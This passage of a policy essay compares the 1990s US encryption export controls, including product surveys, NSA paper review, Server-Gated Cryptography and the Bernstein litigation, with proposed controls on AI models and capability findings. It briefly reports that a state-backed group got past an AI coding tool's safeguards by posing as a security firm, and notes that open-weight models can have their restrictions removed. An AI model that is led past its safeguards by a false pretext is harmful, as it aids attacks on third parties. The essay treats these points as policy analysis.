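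In his order of November 1996, Clinton determined that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available from foreign sources. He also determined that the government could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without exposing classified information. The first determination contradicts the futility view. The second left outsiders no way to check the first, so universities and companies had to find out for themselves what was available abroad.

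### Counting products in 1999 and 2016

The most cited count appeared in June 1999, while House committees were working on the SAFE bill. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The United Kingdom made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. A December 1997 survey had found 656 products in 29 countries. Foreign makers were clearly developing encryption products while the US controls were in force.

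The researchers, at George Washington University and a commercial laboratory, asked for entries on encryption mailing lists, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, where they found most of the new entries. A product could be a complete program, a programmer's toolkit, a chip or a circuit board. For each product, the database recorded the maker, country, type of computer, algorithms and method of distribution. It had no field for sales or users, and a Finnish security suite with customers in a hundred countries and a free program by one enthusiast each counted as one product.

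At least 167 of the 805, about a fifth, offered an algorithm that the researchers classed as strong:

| Algorithm | Key length in bits | Foreign products offering it, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Triple DES | 112 or 168 | 123 |
| IDEA | 128 | 54 |
| Blowfish | 32 to 448 | 36 |
| CAST-128 | up to 128 | 12 |
| RC5 | up to 2,040 | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 167 because some products offered several ciphers. Many of the other products used ordinary DES, which a well-funded attacker could already break. The fifth with stronger ciphers matters more to the futility argument than the total does, and 167 products is still plenty, since one good product would be enough.

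Quality is harder to judge from a list, because a program can use a strong algorithm but choose its keys so badly that an attacker can guess them. Hoffman and colleagues wrote that foreign and American products were comparable on average. They based this on a number of products that the commercial laboratory had bought or downloaded over the years, and reported no tests or scores. The laboratory belonged to Network Associates, which had bought PGP Inc. and was itself American. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobby for looser controls, paid for part of the study. The company and the lobby both had a reason to want a large count, though that doesn't make the count wrong.

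Some of the growth since 1997 may also have come from better searching. Mexico's total rose from one product to six because the researchers found five made by a single company that had existed since 1996.

The strongest evidence on the other side was about market share. In a joint study summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, the Commerce Department and the NSA concluded in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets. Where nobody offered strong encryption, buyers mostly chose American products. The agencies also found that customers could not tell how strong a product was, and sometimes preferred a foreign one because of its label. Both agencies administered the controls, so they too had an interest in the debate, but on this point their study agrees with what the companies were saying about their own sales.

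Brokat, a German company, is the best example of what the controls could do to that position. An advisory panel to the Commerce Department reported in 1998 that Brokat had barely existed four years earlier and now had half the European market. It had entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold a program that sat between an export-grade browser and a website and encrypted the traffic with its own 128-bit encryption. In both cases customers kept their American browsers, and foreign firms earned money by strengthening the browsers' encryption.

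Seventeen years later, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. Officials in the United States and Britain were then discussing whether to require companies to build in a way for the police to read encrypted data, and Schneier's team wanted to know how easily a criminal could buy a product without one.

| | 1999 survey | 2016 survey |
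|---|---|---|
| Products from outside the US | 805 | 546 |
| Products from the US | 963 (December 1997 count) | 304 |
| Countries | 35, without the US | 55, with the US |
| Main ways of finding products | Mailing lists, buyers' guides, web searches | Schneier's blog readers, Wikipedia lists, app stores |
| Basis for judging strength | Algorithms offered | Marketing material |

(In 2016 the researchers could not place the remaining 15 of their 865 products in any country.)

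The fall from 805 to 546 does not mean that foreign supply shrank, because both teams called their lists incomplete, they searched in different ways, and very few products appear on both lists. In 2016, 44 percent of the foreign products were free and almost all software could be downloaded, whereas buyers in 1999 had to order many products by mail. Development had also become harder to tie to one country. When TrueCrypt's anonymous developers abandoned the disk-encryption program in 2014, other programmers continued it in at least three versions, based in France, Germany and Tanzania.

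Schneier and colleagues wrote that Hoffman and colleagues had shown in 1999 that export restrictions did nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption. The data don't establish this, because nobody knows how many foreign products there would have been without the controls, or how good they would have been. Hoffman and colleagues had themselves suggested combining their count of foreign products with economic measures to find out how regulation affected the market.

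The 2016 team also conceded that the most widely used products came from the United States. They argued against weakening those products because clever criminals would switch to others, and the change would mostly affect people who did not care enough to switch. But those people are useful to an intelligence agency that collects ordinary traffic in bulk. Weeraman concedes the same point by including the overseas customers of American vendors among those the controls bound. If American vendors had most of the market, their overseas customers were most of the world's users. The number of alternatives available to those users does not show how long the controls kept them on weak encryption.

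### Intrusion software

The second case this side cites is from December 2013, when the 41 countries then in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. The controls covered the systems that make, deliver and operate such programs, and the technology for developing them, rather than the programs themselves. The main targets were companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments.

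Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, treats this as a repeat of the encryption mistake. The definitions were so vague that they covered legitimate penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own network. Security researchers and industry protested, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule.

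Cody's account stops there, but the controls survived. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted disclosing software flaws and responding to attacks. The Commerce Department's revised rule took effect in March 2022, with an exception that allows most ordinary security work without a licence. The government wrote a bad rule and replaced it a little over eight years after the agreement, so this case does not show that the control could not hold.

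The first version failed because its drafters could not separate an attacker's methods from a defender's, not because the controlled tools were already everywhere. This objection differs from futility and may be more relevant to AI evaluations, where testers find weaknesses with the same prompts and tools that criminals would use to exploit them. Restricting those methods would handicap defenders even before anyone abroad had copied them.

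### The prediction for AI

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the order within three weeks. Commentators quickly cited the 1990s encryption controls. An opinion piece in The New Indian Express, *Holding Fable embargo as mirror* (2026), begins with the MIT Press book and says the old controls collapsed, "having mostly handicapped American firms while the mathematics spread anyway". Sherman's *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. The company QA wrote in a sponsored post for ISACA, an association of information-technology auditors, that "you can't create export controls on mathematics".

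Cody made the fullest case for this view. He granted that controls on the machines that make advanced chips have slowed China's progress, but said that chips are heavy and come from a few factories, while a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. He also argued that the order achieved little because a comparable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, remained on sale. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had completed it more often.

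GPT-5.5 is awkward evidence for this view because OpenAI is an American company, and the government could have sent it the same letter. Its omission shows a gap in the order rather than foreign availability. Under "comparable quality", the old test would also have examined a difference like the one between one success in ten and a higher rate.

The file argument has a similar weakness. Anyone could copy PGP because Zimmermann had given it away, but Anthropic had kept its models' weights on computers it controlled and sold access to the models. The *New Indian Express* piece itself notes that no file had crossed a border. QA drew the same distinction in the post with its remark about mathematics, saying that when a model runs in the cloud, the government's question is whether it can withdraw access. The government could do so within a day. The prediction fits open-weight models much better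 than hosted ones.

Two other cases from the same debate suggest that foreigners did not think they had an equivalent at home. Cody cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, getting past the safeguards by posing as a security firm. Cody argues that no export rule could have caught this. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both cases show how much a rule based on nationality or country can miss. But a state-backed group does not usually deceive an American supplier to get something it can get as easily elsewhere.

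Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, reads the 1990s differently from all of these commentators. He thinks the debates that followed the encryption lawsuits settled that the government can control intangible code. But his claim is about legal authority, which a government may have even when using it does no good.

These arguments are nearly all about access to models, and concern the results and methods of capability tests only indirectly. A score or a prompt is closer to PGP's source code than a hosted model is. If a tester abroad already has the same prompt, forbidding an American tester to publish it restricts only the American. But PGP was public from the start and relied on ideas that had been in print for years. A finding that a laboratory has shown no one is not yet abroad, so the futility argument applies to it only when someone else gets the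 same result from a comparable model.

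## The view that the controls bought decades of delay

Some of the strongest opponents of the encryption controls thought the controls had worked. Diffie and Landau wrote that the policy had succeeded for forty of its fifty years, meaning that few people used strong encryption even after anyone could read about it. On this view, the futility argument judges the controls by the wrong standard. By the early 1980s the government had largely given up on keeping knowledge from spreading, and after that it tried to slow the use of cryptography.

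### The attempt to keep research secret

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers planned a symposium that included several important papers on cryptography. Beforehand, it received a letter warning that the presentations might expose it and the speakers to prosecution under the arms-export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA, according to Wallerstein (1982), *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. The institute went ahead with the symposium. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing, and the government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

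The government had more legal power over inventors who applied for patents. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and the university's side applied for a patent on it in October 1977. Six months later, the Patent Office told him by letter that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed its principles to anyone but federal agents. The letter gave no reason or end date and did not mention an appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests in the press, the Patent Office lifted both orders before the end of 1978.

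The NSA also tried to influence cryptography research through grants. In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA public-key system. He said that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men apply to the NSA for money instead. The foundation funded Adleman anyway, but required him to show it any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to those terms. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment, and the foundation agreed on different wording for his grant.

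The American Council on Education's study group met at the NSA's request. Its nine members included the NSA's general counsel and Davida. The group considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication, but it recommended a voluntary system. The members had no security clearances, so they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed, and they expected more cooperation if review was voluntary. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. An author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers would remain free to ignore the result. Davida dissented, partly because he feared that the system would become compulsory.

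By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a substantial share of a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It had objected to two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those cases ended. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the procedure was still running, that the agency had requested few changes, and that it did not appear to have discouraged research in the long term.

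The record shows that researchers could tolerate the review, but not that it protected much. Diffie and Hellman had described public-key encryption in 1976, four years before the review began, so the review could not keep it secret. The NSA worried that another "blockbuster" might be published, but it had no power to prevent that, and the review applied only to Americans who chose to take part.

### Controlling what people use

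Diffie and Landau argued that the government soon realised it could control the deployment of cryptography even if it could not control its publication. A programmer in Hamburg could read the description of DES in a library, but an office worker there used whatever encryption came with her company's software, which was often American. Export licences could determine what that software contained. The licences also weakened encryption inside the United States, where they did not apply. Diffie and Landau argued that this happened because American companies depended on foreign sales, had to design security in from the start, and found it expensive to sell two versions of a product.

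Because foreign sales mattered so much, the government did not need to forbid anything at home. To get strong encryption, American customers would have had to want it enough to pay for a domestic product, and the National Research Council found that they seldom did.

Uncertainty about licences also affected how companies designed products, long before they applied for a licence. One vendor told the National Research Council that it avoided building its software from separate modules because it feared that reviewers would reject the product if a skilled user could find the internal connection and swap in a stronger cipher. Another company removed all the cryptography from a product, including the user authentication that the rules allowed.

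Most of the cost of a second version came after the programming, because the company had to market, manufacture, support and maintain both. If the software ran on 50 kinds of computer, a second version meant supporting 100 combinations of version and computer.

Netscape sold two versions of its browser. The boxed edition, for the United States and Canada, offered keys of 128 bits or more. The downloadable edition had only export-grade encryption because people abroad could reach the download site. Most Americans who used Netscape had the weaker version because downloading was easier than going to a shop. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it, but the council expected many would not bother.

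The weak version could also reduce the protection of people who had the strong one. Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, explained that programs negotiated to use the strongest method they had in common. A 128-bit browser in Chicago would use 40 bits when it connected to a 40-bit server in Lyon.

Browser makers later found a way to ship strong encryption abroad while limiting which websites could use it. Microsoft called this Server-Gated Cryptography, and Netscape called its version International Step-Up. An export browser contained strong ciphers but offered only weak ones when it first contacted a website. If the site had a special certificate, the browser negotiated again and offered 128-bit keys. At first only financial institutions could get these certificates. Online merchants, insurers and health organisations became eligible in 1999. The restriction ended in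 January 2000, when browser makers also stopped shipping export-grade editions.

A customer in Lyon could thus use strong encryption on his own disk and with his bank, but not with his newspaper. Denning mentioned SafePassage, a foreign program that let a 40-bit browser use 128-bit keys with a website that supported them, but the customer had to know that he needed it. The controls relied on most people keeping their software's default settings.

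### How much delay

Diffie and Landau opposed the policy, though they judged it successful. They called it a Cold War relic, wanted the government to relax the rules of 2000 further, and thought that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. They complained that the rules had left Americans without good security, which could be true only if the rules had an effect. Their case against the controls therefore depended on their verdict, so it was not an admission against interest.

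The forty years they count also include a long period when there was little to delay. By their own account, cryptography after the Second World War was almost entirely military, and the few companies that made the equipment sold it mostly to governments. DES became a public standard in 1977. If the policy began to fail around 1990, as their figure implies, it had held back a published technology for about thirteen years. Even in those years, few businesses had computers that needed to exchange secrets over public networks.

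The best evidence of delay comes from the 1990s, the decade in which the policy is thought to have failed. In 1996 the National Research Council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of cryptography worldwide. They had clearly reduced foreign sales of American products with encryption, and foreign companies had not filled the gap. More than half of the world's information-technology sales came from the United States, and the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no general-purpose software with encryption from a non-American maker. The hundreds of foreign encryption products listed in surveys were therefore a poor substitute for a word processor or database that encrypted its own files.

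The council also examined the brochures of some of those foreign products and found basic mistakes. One British program accepted a one-character key. An Israeli program accepted an empty key and had a vendor-supplied "super-password". These faults support the view that published algorithms did not quickly produce good products. But the council saw no reason to think American programs of the same kind were any better on average, so the export rules cannot explain the faults.

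The main difficulty in testing this view is estimating how many people would have used encryption without the controls. Denning reported that in late 1996 only about 10 percent of 648,613 public websites offered encrypted connections. Only 5 percent of those, or roughly 3,200 sites, had a certificate from an outside company confirming who ran them. Website owners in the United States were free to use strong encryption, so much of the low use was probably due to indifference. The National Research Council thought that indifference and export controls were both responsible but did not estimate how much each contributed. Comparing the United States with other countries would not isolate the effect of the controls, because they had also weakened products sold in the United States.

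Diffie and Landau suggested how the two causes worked together. Encryption needs a large initial investment and brings little benefit until nearly everyone has it, so companies were already reluctant to pay for it, and a modest government obstacle could stop them. This makes the delay plausible, but it also suggests that the same controls would have achieved much less against customers who were eager to buy.

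According to Landau's later article *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the NSA also moved in the mid-1990s from delaying the use of cryptography to helping secure private American communications, but in the 2000s it still promoted an algorithm that its own interceptors could defeat. The controls thus ended partly because the agency lost and partly because it chose to let them go, having found other ways to pursue its aims.

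### The defenders' reasons

In 1979 Inman warned of "a very real and critical danger" that unrestrained public discussion of cryptology would damage the NSA's work. The agency feared that foreign governments would learn to make ciphers it could not break, notice weaknesses in the ciphers they already used, or find clues to American codes. It had reason to worry about old equipment, because some American encryption machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War.

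By the 1990s, defenders of the controls based their argument on how many people used strong encryption. The National Research Council explained the investigation of Zimmermann over PGP by saying that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but 20 million copies might. The major powers already used strong ciphers of their own, and no American export rule could stop them. But the NSA could still read a great deal of other traffic because most of the world's messages were not encrypted.

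The same reasoning explains the ruling that Schneier's textbook could be exported but a disk of its code could not. Critics asked whether officials thought terrorists couldn't type. Officials saw typing in the code as another step where an adversary might make mistakes, and they relied on several such obstacles together. The council described this reasoning without endorsing it, and said the rules looked ridiculous when officials pushed them to an extreme.

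The FBI told the council in a written statement in December 1995 that the controls had quite possibly reduced the number of encryption products Americans bought and slowed their spread. The government had never asked Congress for a law with that effect, so the statement supports Diffie and Landau's account, even though the FBI was on the other side of the dispute.

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who defended the administration's key-recovery policy, wrote that the nation's interests are "served by both code making and code breaking". By code breaking she meant any way of reading encrypted data without the normal key, including a company's recovery of its own files when an employee loses the key. She valued wiretaps because they record suspects in their own words and sometimes reveal a crime in time to prevent it. Denning reported that encryption was involved in 2 percent of 350 cases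 at an FBI computer laboratory in 1994 and 5 or 6 percent of 500 cases in 1996. The problem was growing but still small, rising from about 7 cases to between 25 and 30.

Denning did not defend the 40-bit limit itself. She thought the old controls had made sense when governments mainly broke other governments' codes, but that the growth of electronic commerce required a new approach. She expected vendors to replace short keys with key recovery, but few customers wanted it.

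The defenders also had reason to worry about weak encryption becoming common. The NSA estimated that a $30 million Cray supercomputer would need ten minutes to find a 40-bit key. At that rate, one machine could open 144 messages a day, enough to read a known suspect's mail but far too few to search a busy line for interesting messages. Custom-built chips would have been thousands of times faster, so the NSA's real capacity may have been much greater, but it would still have had to decrypt each message before deciding whether to keep it. The agency therefore gained more from most people not bothering to encrypt than from the exact length of the keys.

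### The comparison with CoCom

Supporters of this view can also cite a larger precedent, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which restricted Western sales of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, call it the longest case study of high-technology export controls in a contest between great powers and write that, for practical purposes, it worked.

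Cold War export controls worked despite major evasions. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools, which helped it build quieter submarines. Norway's trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and its Japanese counterpart recorded the machines as older models that the export controls did not cover. The United States punished both companies, but most evasions brought little response.

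Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM machine, sometimes outbidding one another. The country also had little access to foreign engineers who knew how to use the equipment. These problems lengthened the delay, but the Soviet economy might have wasted many of the machines even if the West had sold them freely.

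Unlike those computers, encryption software needed no engineers to install it and no spare parts, although free programs often lacked the support that companies wanted. The American controls on encryption also had weaker backing from allies. CoCom's 17 members coordinated their rules even without a binding treaty, while governments disagreed about encryption throughout the 1990s and Denmark had no controls on it at all. This suggests that the American controls depended mainly on the popularity of American software and would have weakened as foreign software improved.

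Galeev and Sastry were writing about AI chips, and even for chips they did not expect CoCom's results to be repeated. China has a larger export market, more leverage over materials that Western companies need, and better access to experienced engineers than the Soviet Union had.

### The prediction for AI

On this view, a government or developer can delay the use of a powerful AI model even when the ideas behind it are public. Most customers will use the models that a few large suppliers offer, with the settings those suppliers choose. If a supplier waits six months to release a model that is good at finding software flaws, software companies can repair some of those flaws before attackers get a similar tool. If a foreign equivalent appeared in the seventh month, that would not show that the restriction had failed, because its purpose was to gain those six months.

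Server-Gated Cryptography closely resembles restricted access to a hosted AI model. The developer can run the same model for everyone but allow only approved customers, such as security firms, to use its more dangerous abilities. Developers can control those abilities more tightly than browser makers could control their ciphers, because the model stays on the developer's computers, whereas the strong cipher was already on the user's disk. With an open-weight model, a user who has the file can remove its restrictions.

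Diffie and Landau's three reasons apply poorly to the results and methods of capability tests. A software company stood to lose half its market if it kept strong encryption in a product. AI developers usually give their evaluation reports away, so they would lose no money directly if a government blocked the export of a report. A government might have more influence if it licensed a model on the condition that its test results stay confidential. That would use control over access to the model to keep the findings secret, which is a different mechanism from the one in the 1990s.

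A report is also easy to change at the last moment. Browser makers had to plan for encryption from the start, but an AI developer can delete a table the day before publication. It can write a full report for a government agency and a shorter one for the public with little extra work, and it is under no pressure to give the agency the shorter one too. The full report stays secret only as long as its readers keep it secret. This secrecy depends on controlling publication, which the government failed to make compulsory for cryptography and which the market does not help enforce.

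Elicitation methods are partly an exception, because some of them are ordinary product features. In the example of the 40 hacking tasks, the model's score rose from 6 to 22 when it had a command line and ten attempts at each task. A developer that sells a coding assistant with a command line has already given every customer that method, so leaving it out of the report would achieve very little. A method that needs extra training on a private collection of tasks is easier to keep from customers, because the product does not have to include it.

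The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers is a better precedent for AI capability findings than the export licences are, but it had unusually favourable conditions. Wallerstein listed three: cryptography had only a few dozen active researchers, the NSA was itself expert in the subject, and few papers caused any problem. The developers and official testers who examine unreleased AI models may be few enough to agree on a similar review, but once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it and post a successful prompt. Problem papers would also be much more common, because people who run dangerous capability evaluations are looking for dangerous results. The NSA objected to only 2 of 46 cryptography papers, but AI reviewers would have to make a difficult decision about a large share of the reports.

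The encryption controls could serve the NSA even while a determined minority used PGP, because the agency could still read everyone else's messages. With biological weapons, a single group that learned how to get the necessary help from a model could cause a catastrophe, and a restriction that slowed only casual users would not stop that group. Delay is likely to be more useful against online fraud and routine hacking, where the damage depends more on how many people have easy tools.

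## The view that licensing publication is unlawful, and the Bernstein case

The controls could slow the use of strong encryption only while the government had the legal power to enforce them. In the 1990s three Americans sued, arguing that requiring a licence to publish a program's source code violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. If they were right, a licence requirement for AI capability findings could be unlawful in the United States even if it worked. In the best-known suit, a trial judge and then an appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion less than five months later, so the case carries less legal weight than its fame suggests.

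### Snuffle and the State Department

Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. It relied on a one-way hash function, which turns any input into an output of fixed length and cannot practically be reversed. Programmers use hash functions for jobs such as checking that a file has not changed, and the arms rules did not control them. Snuffle fed the key and earlier characters into a hash function and used the output to scramble the next character. Bernstein thought it absurd to control ciphers but not hash functions, and Snuffle showed how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into a cipher. His code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until a reader added a hash function.

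He described the method in three forms and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them.

| Form | Contents | First answer | Answer from June 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Analysis and equations | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Source code | Two programs in the language C | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Instructions | The same programs rewritten as English prose | Licence needed | Licence needed |

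The department's final position required a licence for some English text as well as for code. Bernstein could publish an English explanation of his idea, but he needed a licence for step-by-step English instructions on how to program it.

Bernstein's list of case papers, *Documents in chronological order*, dates his first letter to the department to 30 June 1992. The trial court's docket confirms that he sued on 21 February 1995, although secondary accounts give other dates. The department changed its answer on the paper four months later.

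The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled for Bernstein three times. Her April 1996 decision was the first to treat source code as speech under the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In December 1996 she found the arms rules unconstitutional, but Clinton had just moved control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules. He won again in the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), and Patel ordered the government not to enforce the rules against anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program.

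The order had almost no practical effect. The next day, the Justice Department publicly demanded continued compliance with the export rules. On 22 September the appeals court suspended the whole order without explanation, according to the digital-rights group EFF's list of case papers. Bernstein had won every round but still could not freely post four pages of code.

### The ruling of 6 May 1999

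On appeal, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher, who wrote the main opinion, started from the rule that American courts treat a prior restraint, such as a duty to get permission before publishing, more harshly than punishment afterwards. Courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional because people who need a licence tend to censor themselves and because outsiders can't easily see when an official abuses the power to refuse one.

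Fletcher then asked whether Bernstein could bring a facial challenge, which attacks a licensing system as a whole and does not require the challenger to apply for a licence and be refused first. The Supreme Court had allowed such a challenge in 1988, in a case about a mayor's power to license newspaper vending boxes. The Court required that officials have wide discretion over who may speak, and that the activity they license be close enough to expression to create a real risk of censorship.

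The Commerce rules clearly met the condition about discretion, because they let officials refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests, with no more specific guidance. The government promised that officials would not discriminate by content. Fletcher called this irrelevant, since people grow cautious when an official has unlimited power to refuse them, even if the official never abuses it.

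The harder question was whether source code was expression. Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until another program has translated it into object code. Cryptographers exchange ideas in source code, much as mathematicians do in equations, because it states a method precisely and lets colleagues build a working copy to test. Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT, gave the court the example of an ancient method for finding a square root. The user guesses the root, divides the number by the guess, averages the guess and the result, and repeats. Abelson wrote the method in a few lines of code to show that a program can express knowledge of how to do something.

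The government did not seriously dispute that cryptographers used code in this way. It argued that source code differs from blueprints, recipes and how-to manuals because it can make a computer act without telling the user anything. The NSA had recommended controlling encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does". Fletcher answered that people write source code partly to be read, and that speech doesn't lose its protection just because it also has a function. She noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not give the government more power over speech.

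The government also compared its rules to a general law, such as a building code, that affects speech only incidentally. A city could misuse building permits to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but it would rarely have the chance, whereas encryption officials regularly reviewed scientific writing. The rules covered only exports, but Fletcher did not think this helped the government, because Bernstein was defending his own right to speak, not a foreigner's right to listen. The rules also counted posting on the internet and speaking to foreigners inside the United States as exports.

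After allowing the challenge, the court examined the rules themselves. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court had listed the safeguards that a system for licensing speech needs.

| Freedman safeguard | Encryption rules in 1999 |
|---|---|
| A short, fixed time limit | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred an application to the President, and none on internal appeals except "a reasonable time" |
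| Prompt review by a judge | None |
| The government must go to court to stop the speech and prove its case | The court did not decide whether this applied |

The rules lacked adequate time limits and judicial review, so Fletcher did not need to rule on the remaining safeguard. She concluded that they let the government hold up speech indefinitely without clear criteria. The ruling also protected Bernstein's English instructions, because they were a translation of the code and, if anything, closer to ordinary protected speech. The government asked the court to at least leave in place the rules for encryption hardware and object code. Fletcher thought these could be separated in principle, but she declined to rewrite the regulations line by line and upheld Patel's order.

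Fletcher added that if the government meant to slow the spread of encryption methods, as opposed to products, it was deliberately holding back a science, which appeared to strike at the core of the First Amendment. Diffie and Landau had measured the success of the controls by how few people used encryption. Fletcher's distinction bears on the case for delay because it leaves more room for slowing the sale of products than the circulation of ideas.

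### What the judges disputed and left open

Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but saw merit in the other side. He thought encryption source code was both communication between programmers and a means of controlling computers, and that the First Amendment did not protect the second aspect. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, since few people could read it and most who wanted it were trying to keep their messages private. He also thought the rules were not aimed at ideas, because they covered encryption devices of every kind and did not stop anyone from printing a scholarly article with code in it. Nelson would have rejected the challenge to the whole system but let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional in his own case, where he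 might well win. All three judges therefore accepted that Bernstein used his code to express ideas, but they differed on whether scholars like him were typical enough to justify striking down the system for everyone.

The court did not rule on object code, because Snuffle contained none. Fletcher stressed that much software is not expressive, and she did not decide how strictly courts should judge a licensing rule with clear criteria and proper safeguards.

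She also did not rule on national security. The Supreme Court has suggested that the government may stop a publication that would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation, but the government did not claim that Snuffle would. Delay was attractive to the NSA because the loss of intelligence that officials feared would build up over years and across many users. No single publication would cause that loss, so the government would have found it hard to make that claim and justify a prior restraint.

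### How the case ended

In June 1999 the government asked for a rehearing by a larger panel. The court agreed on 30 September, two weeks after the White House announced its new encryption policy, and withdrew the May opinion. After the rules of January 2000 freed most published source code, the court cancelled the rehearing, and both sides recommended returning the case to the trial court. According to EFF, Bernstein wanted Patel to examine what the new rules meant. The appeals court sent the case back on 11 April 2000.

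Bernstein still thought the rules too burdensome and filed a new complaint in January 2002. Patel ruled for the government on 8 July 2003. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she found he lacked standing, meaning he had not suffered a sufficient personal injury to bring the case. According to other accounts, she found that the dispute was not ripe, meaning not yet concrete enough for a court to decide. Either way, she did not rule that the 2000 rules were constitutional.

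A withdrawn opinion binds no court, including the one that issued it, but judges can still find its reasoning persuasive. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit noted that the *Bernstein* opinion no longer had legal force and called it "nonetheless illuminating".

Seven and a half years passed between Bernstein's first letter and the rules that let him publish, and no court order protected him for long. A government that required a licence to publish AI findings could likewise lose in court and still enforce its rule for years. Unlike encryption methods, an AI capability finding may not stay useful for that long.

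### Karn, Junger and the law on functional code

Philip Karn, an engineer, sued over the State Department's refusal to treat a disk of source code from Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* like the printed book. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against him, holding that the arms-export law barred courts from reviewing the department's classification, and that the rules were lawful because they targeted the code's function and not any message. The appeals court sent the case back in January 1997 because control of encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, and it did not rule on his free-speech claim.

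Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. He lost before a trial judge in 1998, and Nelson relied on that decision in his dissent. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Kentucky, Michigan and Tennessee, reversed the trial judge's decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Unlike the Bernstein opinion, *Junger v. Daley* remains binding precedent in those four states.

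But Junger won less than Bernstein had. The Sixth Circuit told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which lets the government burden speech to serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, if it burdens no more speech than necessary. The government also has to show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it materially, so the futility argument bears on whether the rule is constitutional. The export rules had excused officials from considering whether foreigners could get the same software elsewhere, but a judge applying this test could hardly ignore that question.

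In 2001 the Second Circuit applied the same test and ruled against a publisher, Eric Corley, who had posted the source and object code of a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* the court presumed that programmers communicate with each other through both kinds of code. It still upheld the federal law that barred him from posting the program, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs. The court also held that a command from a person to a computer is not speech.

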